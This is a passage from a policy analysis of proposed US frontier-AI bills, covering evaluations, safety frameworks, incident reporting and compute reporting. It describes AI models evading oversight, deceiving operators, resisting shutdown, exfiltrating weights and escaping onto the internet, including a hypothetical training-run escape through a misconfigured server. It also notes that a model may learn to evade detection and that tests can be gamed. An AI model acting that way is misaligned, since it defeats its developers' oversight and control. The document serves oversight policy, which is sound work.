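S. 5616 would require more than the other bills during training. Within a year of enactment, a new Commerce Department office would issue standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques", limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. For example, a standard might require a company to strip its training text of laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses. The government's cybersecurity agency would develop or identify separate standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have to follow both sets of standards and report how they did so.

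Such reports can show that a company filtered its training data and restricted access to its model's weights, but the model can still learn dangerous information from text that passed the filter. The bill therefore adds a test of the finished model.

The office would first establish a baseline for how far a person could get in creating one of these threats without a frontier model. It would then design an evaluation of how much a model adds. If novices could complete two of ten steps toward making a toxin with a search engine, and six with the model's help, the model's contribution would be the four additional steps. A model that only repeats what is in a library would score low, even if its answers sounded alarming.

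The developer would run this evaluation itself before deployment and submit the results with its written notice. The Under Secretary in charge of the office could ask for more material, and a review that can end in a refusal might follow. Because every developer would use the same test, officials could compare developers' models. But a developer that knew the test in advance could train its model to do well on it, so the office would need to keep some of the questions secret, even from the people running the test. The bill doesn't address this. It also forbids the office from requiring tests for any other risk, so a developer could pass without checking whether its model deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

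### The materials the government could request under S. 2938

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took nearly the opposite approach in S. 2938. Their U.S. Senate bill requires few documents and would give the government access to the model itself. Each covered developer must take part in an Energy Department testing program and provide, on request, whatever materials the program needs. The bill names five kinds:

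- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights or other adjustable parameters;
- its "interface engine or other implementation";
- detailed information about its training, its architecture (how its parts fit together) and other aspects.

The bill doesn't define "interface engine". The drafters may have meant "inference engine", the usual name for the software that runs a trained model and produces its answers.

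Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training in case the computers fail. Because the list does not require a finished model, the department could request one of these copies in June 2028, halfway through the laboratory's run. Testers could then measure the model's abilities as they grew, which would give the government more information than any report the company wrote about itself.

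Nobody can tell from reading a model's weights whether it contains the knowledge needed to attack a power grid. Testers have to run the model, question it and try to defeat its safeguards, which requires specialized chips and skilled staff. If they have the weights, they can retrain the model to remove those safeguards, as someone who stole the weights might. The department would also collect evidence on loss of control and scheming, which the evaluations in S. 5616 do not cover.

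### Safety frameworks, model reports and the registry

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists the framework's contents as risk thresholds, assessment procedures, security for model weights, and decisions about internal and external deployment. Companies would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these terms closely track state laws.

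Many leading developers already have such documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy, after twenty had promised one. The policies in METR's original 2024 comparison all used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. The company commits in advance to add specified protections or hold the model back if it reaches a threshold.

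A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so breaking a commitment in it would violate federal law, which gives companies a reason to commit to little. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* noted that the June draft did not prescribe any safety practices and left each developer to write its own. The FRONTIER Act would change this somewhat by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

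The second public document concerns a particular model, and developers usually call it a model card or system card. Every frontier developer would have to publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The document would cover the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It would also describe each catastrophic risk assessment, its results, and how far outsiders took part. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the document, although the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

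The report need not include the number of operations used in training or anything about the training data, so it wouldn't show how far a model exceeded the 10^26 threshold. "At the same time" also means that the Commerce Department could learn of the laboratory's model on the same morning in March 2029 as the laboratory's customers. If a developer first supplies a model under secrecy for security reasons, it may delay publication but must send the report to the department by the day of that deployment.

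To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, companies could redact what they publish. They would have to explain the redactions, keep the redacted text for at least five years, and send the department an unredacted copy.

Large developers would also have to register. Starting one year after enactment, they could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. A privately held company would have to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company would only have to list owners of 50 percent or more, perhaps because securities law already requires its large shareholders to identify themselves.

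Lori Trahan's office describes the result as a public registry. The bill requires the department to publish a list of the developers that have filed, "excluding the contact information". The bill does not make clear whether the list would show owners. A list of only company names would satisfy the text, but the drafters would not have needed to exclude contact information if they had expected only names.

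The registry identifies companies, not projects, so a laboratory could renew its statement each year and start three training runs in between without mentioning any of them. A new developer might not be listed until well into its first frontier run. A company that already meets the revenue and spending tests becomes a large frontier developer when it begins that run, and it then has 90 days to register and publish a framework. If the run took 145 days, more than 60 percent of it could be over by the deadline.

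### Disclosure through the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, and the bills that rely on it ask different questions. Under H.R. 8094, the commission would have a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later. Developers would have to disclose:

- a summary of where the training data came from and how the company collected it, with a broad description of its size and composition;
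- the model's intended purposes, known limits and past changes;
- its results on standard tests, including its precautions in areas such as medicine, weapons, elections, lending and hiring;
- the computing power used to train and operate it.

This covers much of what the FRONTIER Act's model report omits. It would let outsiders see, for example, that a medical assistant was trained mostly on English-language sources, or roughly check whether a company's stated operation count was plausible. Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that the public could at least get some idea of how companies train and test their models.

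The bill also covers some developers that train models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company is covered if it offers a model that performs strongly at tasks that pose serious risks, has more than 10 million monthly users, has more than 10 million monthly downloads, or was trained above the threshold. A popular model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore count. Fully open-source models are exempt.

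H.R. 8094 and the FRONTIER Act treat secrecy in opposite ways. H.R. 8094 doesn't list trade secrets among the permitted reasons for a redaction, so the public might see more than under the FRONTIER Act. But it allows companies to redact what they submit to the commission as well as what they publish, and it doesn't require them to give the government a complete copy. A company that cited cybersecurity could withhold the same passage from both the commission and the public.

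In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, proposed another bill that relies on the FTC. The commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). In a December 2025 letter published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the four had called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and said they wanted companies to keep disclosing security and safety developments as they monitored their models.

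Food companies measure calories by standard methods, so shoppers can compare two boxes of cereal, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests, and a model card may leave out a test that went badly. H.R. 8094 comes closer to a food label because it refers to public or industry benchmarks, but the commission's rules would determine whether two companies' results were comparable.

### Models that only the developer's staff use

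In December 2028, the laboratory's researchers start using the new model to write code and run experiments. S. 5616 and H.R. 8094 require nothing at this point. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their own assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must do so at least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the department accepts. The first summary to cover this model could arrive as late as February, after staff had been using it for months.

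Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organizations asked Senate leaders in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, and they said companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

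The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to that request. Its government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the laboratory's staff would have to wait for tests in December and its customers for further tests in March. The outline that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in November also includes safety frameworks and incident reporting. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would require a license for release, which does not by itself restrict what the company's own staff do with the model before then.

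If a developer's duty begins when it uses a model internally, the bill needs to define "use" carefully. Developers constantly run unfinished models to test them and to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. Counting all of that as use would require evaluators to approve a model before its developer could finish training it. But if only use for other work counted, a company could avoid the duty by describing a lot of real research as testing.

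### Whether published frameworks say enough about a run in progress

A framework describes what a company will do in general, so the government couldn't learn from it, for example, that a training run began in April, that the model started to show skill at hacking in July, or that the company skipped a planned test in October to save time. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* similarly objects that outside researchers usually become involved after something has gone wrong, whereas the Pentagon stations its own staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers told the Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

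Supporters of publication have several answers. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also backs H.R. 8094, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. Competitors and journalists can also act on a public document without waiting for an agency, and an auditor can check the company against its framework. The yearly audit could uncover the skipped test, although, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, only the very large developers would have a licensed auditor judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, calls "a visibility bill at heart", would also provide information through confidential incident reports and the summaries of internal use.

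These answers work well for finished models but less well for training. An audit might come many months after the skipped test, an incident report is filed only after an incident, and the summaries begin only when staff put the model to use. A small amendment would close most of the gap. Large developers must already update their registration when its information changes materially, so Congress could require the statement to list planned and current training runs, with their expected size and dates. The company needs those figures to book the chips, so reporting them would take very little extra work.

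### Whether handing over weights creates a target for thieves

The objection to S. 2938 is that it could spread the AI models it is meant to control. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the Energy Department collected weights from every leading developer, a spy who broke into one system could take them all. The bill does not specify how the department must store or eventually destroy what it receives. S. 5616, by contrast, would require its new office to establish procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information.

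The Energy Department already guards nuclear weapons designs, and may well be better than a fast-growing company at keeping secrets from foreign governments. The testing under S. 2938 would be classified, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can face criminal charges under existing law. But the company would still have its own copy, so the government's would add to the total risk even if it were very secure.

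Testers don't need to take away a copy of the model. The bill says the materials "may include" weights and limits requests to what is necessary for the program, so the department could send its staff to work on an isolated computer at the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may similarly require private auditors to review material on its premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and removal.

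When the government tests a model on site, it depends on the company's machines and must trust that the model it tests is the one the company will release. Inspectors could check that the models match by using a standard program to reduce the whole weight file to a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. They would record the code during the test and compare it at release. The model can't be reconstructed from the code, so the code would be useless to a thief. S. 2938 currently requires developers to "provide to the Secretary" the materials requested. If the bill let them provide secure access instead, the department could run nearly all the same tests without keeping its own copy of the weights.

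## Reports of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents

A developer can prepare a model report months ahead because it chooses the release date, but incidents are unplanned. A law requiring incident reports therefore has to specify in advance which events must be reported, when a developer is considered to know about one, how soon it must report, which office receives the report, and what happens afterward.

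The rule on what a developer must know before the clock starts matters as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on March 1, a monitoring program flags odd network traffic on March 10, and engineers confirm the theft on March 20. A seven-day deadline expires on March 17 if the alert starts the clock, and on March 27 if the clock starts at confirmation. If the clock started with the theft, the deadline would pass on March 8, two days before the company had any sign of it.

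Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a legislative proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026. The proposal and the draft Great American AI Act overlapped most on incident reporting. Khan thought the hard part would be defining what triggers a report.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

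The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It does not itself set a threshold based on computing operations. A company that modifies someone else's model would be covered only if the Secretary determines that the change brings the model up to a threshold, so a start-up that fine-tunes a model for legal work would probably be exempt.

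A covered developer would have to report seven kinds of "activity":

| What the developer must report | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Excludes some behavior that appears only in tests |
| Theft of weights, or a model's own attempt to send them out | An attempted theft must have had a credible chance of success |
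| Ability to enable or speed up attacks on important software or infrastructure | Must be on a scale that could pose serious risks |
| Ability to speed up or automate AI research | The model must show it "when unprompted" |
| Ability to help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Must help people who would otherwise lack the ability |
| A near miss that would have posed a serious risk | Only luck or other outside circumstances prevented it, not the developer's safeguards |
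| Anything else Commerce adds by regulation | Must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety |

Three of the seven concern what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. If a laboratory's tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the laboratory would have a week to report this, even if it had not released the model.

However, a model rarely gains an ability on a particular date. A model in training might find 20 percent of the flaws in a test program in May, 40 percent in June and 60 percent in July, and the bill doesn't specify which result starts the reporting period. Commerce could solve this by naming a test and a score. The clause on AI research uses the word "unprompted," but developers normally tell a model what research to do. If the word means without instructions, a model that did half the laboratory's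 research on request would fall outside the clause.

The exclusion for tests applies only if the test was designed to elicit the behavior, the model is not in production use, and the behavior is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". For example, testers might tell a model that they are about to shut it down, to see whether it lies to prevent this. Such a test is meant to show how the model would behave in real use, so the more realistic the test is, the more likely it is that the company would have to report a bad result.

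The seven days start on the date the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the activity has occurred. Commerce could shorten the period and would have to require faster reports of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, though the bill sets no specific deadline for these. The report would describe what happened, when the developer discovered it, any known cause or attacker, and the likely consequences for security or safety. The developer would have to supplement the report as it learned more.

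Commerce would have 48 hours to pass on an urgent report to ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, both minority leaders and six committee chairs. The rule for other reports seems to contain a drafting error. It gives Commerce 30 days to tell the same people about reports under "paragraph (2)", which in that subsection refers to the supplements. Under a literal reading, Congress might never hear of an ordinary report that needed no supplement.

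The department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. But nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and no government could use the information "to regulate" that developer. Agencies could still use it to prevent or reduce a risk to the public, and a court could still hold the developer liable on evidence obtained independently. These protections make it safer for developers to report candidly, but they also make it necessary to distinguish reducing a risk from regulating the developer that created it, which is difficult.

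### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has a shorter list. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

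Only the second clause, on harm, requires that harm actually occur, and its threshold is high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model attacked a hospital's computers without human direction and ten patients died, the harm clause probably wouldn't apply, but the company might still have to report the attack as a loss of control.

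The FRONTIER Act does not count a dangerous ability as a critical safety incident. The government would normally learn of the nerve agent result through the model report at release or, for larger developers, through the regular summary of risks from internal use. Moran's bill would therefore fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could enact both bills.

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident from the time it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A developer can rarely establish within three days who stole a model or how, but it can report that the weights were stolen, so that officials can warn other laboratories that the same thief might target.

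The required contents suit a quick report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything Commerce adds by regulation. A developer may amend its report "as necessary", but unlike Moran's bill, this one does not expressly require it to send later findings. Combining the 72-hour deadline with Moran's requirement for supplements would give the government an early warning and, later, an explanation.

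Both versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would require developers to report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The draft would have them report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, while the FRONTIER Act would have them report to a law enforcement agency. Law enforcement makes sense if someone is using a model to build a bomb. But the police may not know what to do about a model that is copying itself between data centers, and the Commerce Department might not find out for another two days.

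### Incident provisions in the other bills

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, has the broadest definition of an incident. An "adverse AI incident" includes a loss-of-control scenario, scheming, a risk that an adversary will weaponize a system, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover minor errors such as a chatbot exceeding a requested word count.

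The bill uses this definition for testing rather than as a trigger for reports, where it would be unworkable. The Energy Department's testing program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident, and the broad definition lets testers look for many kinds of problems. Developers would have no deadline for reporting an incident. The department could ask for information about an incident only if it already knew about it.

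Hashim and colleagues do not specify which incidents developers would have to report, or by when, under the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act or the revised FRONTIER Act, although the outline of the SAFE AI Act includes incident reporting. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. A separate Senate bill of July 21, 2026, would improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents, according to FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

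### An unauthorized internet connection

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Whether a developer would have to report a similar event in the hypothetical training run that began in April 2028 depends largely on the bills' definitions.

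On Monday, October 2, 2028, the laboratory's model is undergoing reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. It gets online through a misconfigured server and downloads some public software, but does not contact anyone or cause any damage. At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, an engineer reads the logs, concludes that the model opened the connection itself, and closes the connection.

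| Proposal | Would the laboratory have to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if Commerce has designated the model | October 11 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Only if this is a "loss of control" | 4 p.m. on October 7 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Depends on the draft's definition of a critical safety incident | October 17 or 19, depending on whether the count starts with the event or its discovery |
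| S. 2938 | No, although it is an adverse AI incident | None |

Moran's bill fits the event best, because the model circumvented a safeguard and obtained unauthorized access to a system. The exclusion for tests doesn't apply, since the laboratory was training the model and wasn't trying to provoke an escape. But if Commerce designates models by their measured abilities, the bill may not yet cover an untested model that is still in training.

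Loss of control is the only reporting category in the FRONTIER Act that might apply, because the model took no weights, caused no harm and made no attempt to hide what it was doing. The bill does not define the term. The laboratory could argue that it never lost control, because an engineer ended the connection as soon as anyone noticed. The Commerce Department could answer that the model had been acting outside its developer's limits for more than two days. The text slightly favors the department, because it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk for deception but not for loss of control, which suggests that smaller losses of control count.

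The laboratory could also argue that a model still in training is not a frontier model, because a frontier model must be "made available or used" in commerce. If that argument succeeded, the law would exclude many of the incidents that happen before a company's staff or customers start using a model. OpenAI's June proposal, which Khan reproduces, would exclude this incident more clearly, because it covers only incidents "involving deployed models".

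If Congress had enacted the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would have been in force since July 2028. Government evaluators working inside the laboratory might see the logs themselves. The laboratory would not yet need a license under the MONITOR Act because it was not trying to release the model.

If OpenAI reasonably believed by September 20, the date of the pause, that a reportable event had occurred, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on September 23 and a seven-day deadline on September 27, both before training resumed.

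### The precedent in cybersecurity

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. But Congress left the agency to decide by regulation which incidents and operators the law covers, and the duty to report could not begin until the agency had done so.

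The agency had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. It published its proposal in spring 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, Khan wrote that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. She expected that "critical safety incident" could provoke the same long dispute, and that its definition would determine whether the government learned of real events or received "noise or nothing".

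Moran's bill carries much the same risk. It describes the reportable activity in detail, but a developer would have no duty until Commerce designated it. Commerce would have 180 days for this task, which is similarly difficult, and if it missed the deadline, nobody would have to report. The FRONTIER Act puts both the operation threshold and the four triggers in the statute, so the duty could begin once Commerce set up a confidential channel for reports, but courts and company lawyers would have to work out what "loss of control" means.

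Congress could avoid most of this by writing a usable definition into the law and letting Commerce refine it later. For example, a loss of control could mean that a model, without authorization, gets past a technical restriction and reaches a system outside its assigned environment. That definition would cover the October incident but not the overlong chatbot answer.

### Too many reports or too few

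A broad trigger could produce many reports. If a model attempted ten million practice tasks during reinforcement learning and tried to get around a restriction in one of every 100,000, it would make 100 such attempts in a single training run. Under Moran's bill, each could be a reportable activity with its own seven-day deadline, unless Commerce allowed companies to combine them. Officials reading many reports of trivial attempts could overlook a serious one.

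The danger of receiving too many reports is smaller for AI than for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity agency estimated in its 2024 proposal that its rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, while Khan counted roughly five frontier laboratories. A small expert staff could read several hundred reports a year from five companies. A pattern of minor escapes might also be a useful warning.

Too few reports would be harder to notice, because an incident with no outside victim may be known only to the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, an incident that prompted new legislation within days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Hugging Face, the outside victim in that case, had published its own account five days before OpenAI did. Americans for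 Responsible Innovation and its co-signers told senators in September that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments.

A reporting duty that depends on what a developer knows also gives the developer a reason not to look for problems. A laboratory that never examined its training logs would have missed the October connection and had nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring a large developer's safety framework to explain how it identifies critical safety incidents. Moran's bill has no comparable requirement, but it limits how the government can use reports, so a company has less to lose by finding a problem.

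Even if developers reported honestly, a decline in reports would be hard to interpret. Training a model against every escape attempt its developer detects may stop the model from trying to escape, or may teach it to try only when detection is unlikely.

Another gap is incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan points out that a developer cannot observe what happens on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public file a report, so a cloud company or researcher who saw such a model break into a network could tell Commerce. But the Act would not require them to report it, or require Commerce to review the report.

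A broad definition of a safety incident would be easier to manage if the deadline depended on how serious the event was. Stolen weights, or a model that reaches an outside system, would justify a report within 72 hours. Developers could report failed attempts to get around a restriction as a regular count, with a few examples and the number of tasks they had monitored. Officials could then tell a drop in attempts from a drop in monitoring. Congress could add that count to the FRONTIER Act's regular summaries of risks from internal use.

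## Reports from data center owners, chip sellers and cloud providers

Nearly all the reports described so far would come from developers, and a developer could leave things out or not report at all. The companies that supply its computing power have their own records. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, tracks how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that it can charge them. S. 5616 would place requirements on these suppliers, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would not.

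Suppose a developer tells the government that it used 8 × 10^25 operations to train its model, just under the 10^26 threshold, but its cloud provider's invoices show that it rented 30,000 chips for 120 days. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they performed about 1.2 × 10^26. Failed runs, small experiments and serving customers could explain the difference, but they would have to account for a little over a third of the total. An official who saw both figures would know to ask the developer about the difference.

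The same invoices could reveal an undeclared run. At $2.50 per chip per hour, this customer would owe about $216 million, and a provider would be very unlikely to overlook an account that size. A provider's report wouldn't depend on the customer's revenue, so it could also reveal a run by a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the June 2026 draft would have exempted.

However, if a developer owns its data centers, it files both the supplier's report and the developer's report. The nearest outside source is then whoever sold it the chips.

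### The list of large data centers

U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 would require anyone who owns a "covered data center" to report it to the new AI office in the Commerce Department. The bill defines a covered data center as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. The report would have to include only the owner's name and the facility's location.

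Biden's order also required companies to report each cluster's computing power. It covered clusters that a company was still acquiring or developing, so officials could learn about a cluster before it was running. S. 5616 applies only to a person who "owns" a covered data center, which suggests that the duty to report begins once the machines are in place.

The office might try to add its own questions, because the bill lets it set the reporting procedures. But for customer checks, S. 5616 lists what companies must collect "at a minimum" and lets the office add to the list. It has no such wording for data centers, so an owner could argue that the office may not ask for anything else.

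It may also be unclear which company counts as the owner. At many sites one company owns the building, another owns the computers and a third rents them. Because the bill defines a data center as a set of machines, the owner of the computers would probably have to report. But if two companies each owned half the machines in a building, neither would own a covered data center, even if the building as a whole met the threshold.

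### From 10^20 operations a second to 10^26 operations

The two thresholds in S. 5616, one for sites and one for models, are a million seconds apart:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No site trains at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run would take about 29 days. The table shows the same calculation for smaller sites, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second.

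| Chips at the site | Theoretical capacity (operations per second) | Days to 10^26 at full capacity | Days to 10^26 at 40 percent | On the S. 5616 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 29 | 72 | No |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 58 | 145 | No |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 116 | 289 | No |

The hypothetical laboratory that starts training in April 2028 has 40,000 chips, too few for its data center to be on the list, even though training its model takes twice the threshold number of operations. To cover every site that could perform 10^26 operations within six months at 40 percent of capacity, the site threshold would have to be about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a sixth of the bill's figure.

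A site's computing capacity also depends on the number format used to measure it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. S. 5616 doesn't specify a format. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest one, in which case 50,000 of these chips would be enough to put a site on the list. An owner who wanted to keep a site off the list could count 16-bit operations instead, which would halve the measured capacity of these chips.

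### What officials could learn from the list

With a list of sites, officials would know where the largest concentrations of computing power were and whom to call about them. They would also notice unfamiliar owners more easily. The list could help with a weakness of S. 2938, under which the Energy Department can request information from developers but has to find them first.

However, the list would not show who was using a site or what they were using it for. A site at the threshold, running at 40 percent of capacity, could complete about a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. Its entry would look the same whether it was used for those runs or only to answer chatbot users' questions. And because owners would not have to state capacity, officials couldn't tell a site that barely qualified from one ten times as large.

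Training across several sites would weaken the list further, because the definition counts only machines that are "physically co-located". In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites regularly exchange their adjustments to keep the copies identical. Links between cities are slower than cables within a building, so the chips may wait longer for each exchange, but the method works. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model on chips in several data centers.

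Three sites with 40,000 chips each have a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. Even at 30 percent of that capacity, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 32 days, and none of them would be on the list. A developer might split training this way because it couldn't get enough electricity in one place, not because it was hiding anything. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because distant sites can generate the practice answers, and only those answers and the updated weights have to be sent between sites.

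Congress could count linked sites together, but the owner of one site may not know which others are being used for the same model. A cloud provider can add up a customer's use across all its own sites, so reporting by customer would work better than reporting by site.

### Checks on foreign customers

S. 5616 does deal with customers, but only foreign ones. The office would have a year to issue "know-your-customer" standards, a term borrowed from banking, for cloud providers and for sellers of chips and computers in certain export-control categories. When dealing with a foreign person, a company would have to collect:

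- the customer's name and, where applicable, internet address;
- the location from which the customer will use the product;
- information on beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the customer, perhaps through a chain of other companies;
- anything else that Commerce officials consider appropriate.

The standards would also have to cover how companies keep this information, protect customers' privacy, and identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Apart from those national security reports, the bill requires suppliers to report only on their own compliance. The office would routinely learn that a provider was checking its foreign customers, but not who those customers were.

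These rules would reach well beyond AI. One of the export-control categories, 3A001, includes radiation-hardened circuits. The definition of a cloud provider has no minimum size, so a company that rented a small web server to a bakery in Lyon would have to check the bakery's ownership.

But a foreign laboratory could easily avoid the checks. The bill treats any entity organized under American law as a "United States person", whoever owns it. If the laboratory rented 40,000 chips through a Delaware subsidiary, the standards would not require the provider to ask who owned the subsidiary. The standards would not apply to ordinary American developers either, so the government could not use them to check what most frontier developers report.

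The April 2024 framework from four of the same senators proposed broader oversight of what Sen. Jack Reed's office called "frontier model hardware". Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have had to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. Reports of heavy use could have exposed an undeclared training run by an American company. By December, the senators had dropped the reports of use but kept the vetting of foreign customers.

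Biden's order had also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This rule too would have covered only foreigners, but the reports would at least have concerned training runs.

### Later bills on frontier AI

S. 2938, the 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would place no duty on suppliers. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud use. The department would update the plan every year. Such monitoring could detect a training run while it was happening, which a list of data centers can't do, but it would require a new law or existing legal authority.

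The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would not require any reports from data center owners, chip sellers or cloud providers as such. A cloud company that trains its own frontier model would have a developer's duties for that model, but not for models its customers train. Large developers would have to file a registration statement, but would not have to say in it where they train or how much computing power they have. The nearest provision covers emergency orders to stop work on a model, which would also bind anyone who knows of such an order and acts in concert with the developer. A cloud provider might therefore have to stop supplying chips for a customer's training run.

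The June 2026 draft behind that bill seems to have been the same in this respect. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions data centers only in connection with two studies by Congress's audit agency, one on security and one on liquid cooling. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which is based on a reading of all 269 pages, found two categories of company with reporting duties, both of them developers. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act also focus on developers, one through government evaluators and the other through licenses. It is unclear whether either has a smaller provision on suppliers.

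The sponsors' statements on the June draft, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, don't mention data centers or cloud providers, which the draft leaves out. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's law, which places those duties on developers. That may be one reason for the omission. The sponsors may also have seen little to gain from a dispute with a second group of large companies.

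Congress could restore the check on developers with a narrow rule requiring cloud providers to report any customer, American or foreign, that used more than about 35 million chip-hours in a year. That is half the time needed for 10^26 operations at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, so a customer that split a run of more than 10^26 operations evenly between two providers would still be reported. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rule would apply only to customers spending about $87 million a year or more. It would need to count operations instead of hours as chips improved, and a developer could avoid it by using its own chips or a foreign provider.

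### Data center reports to environmental agencies

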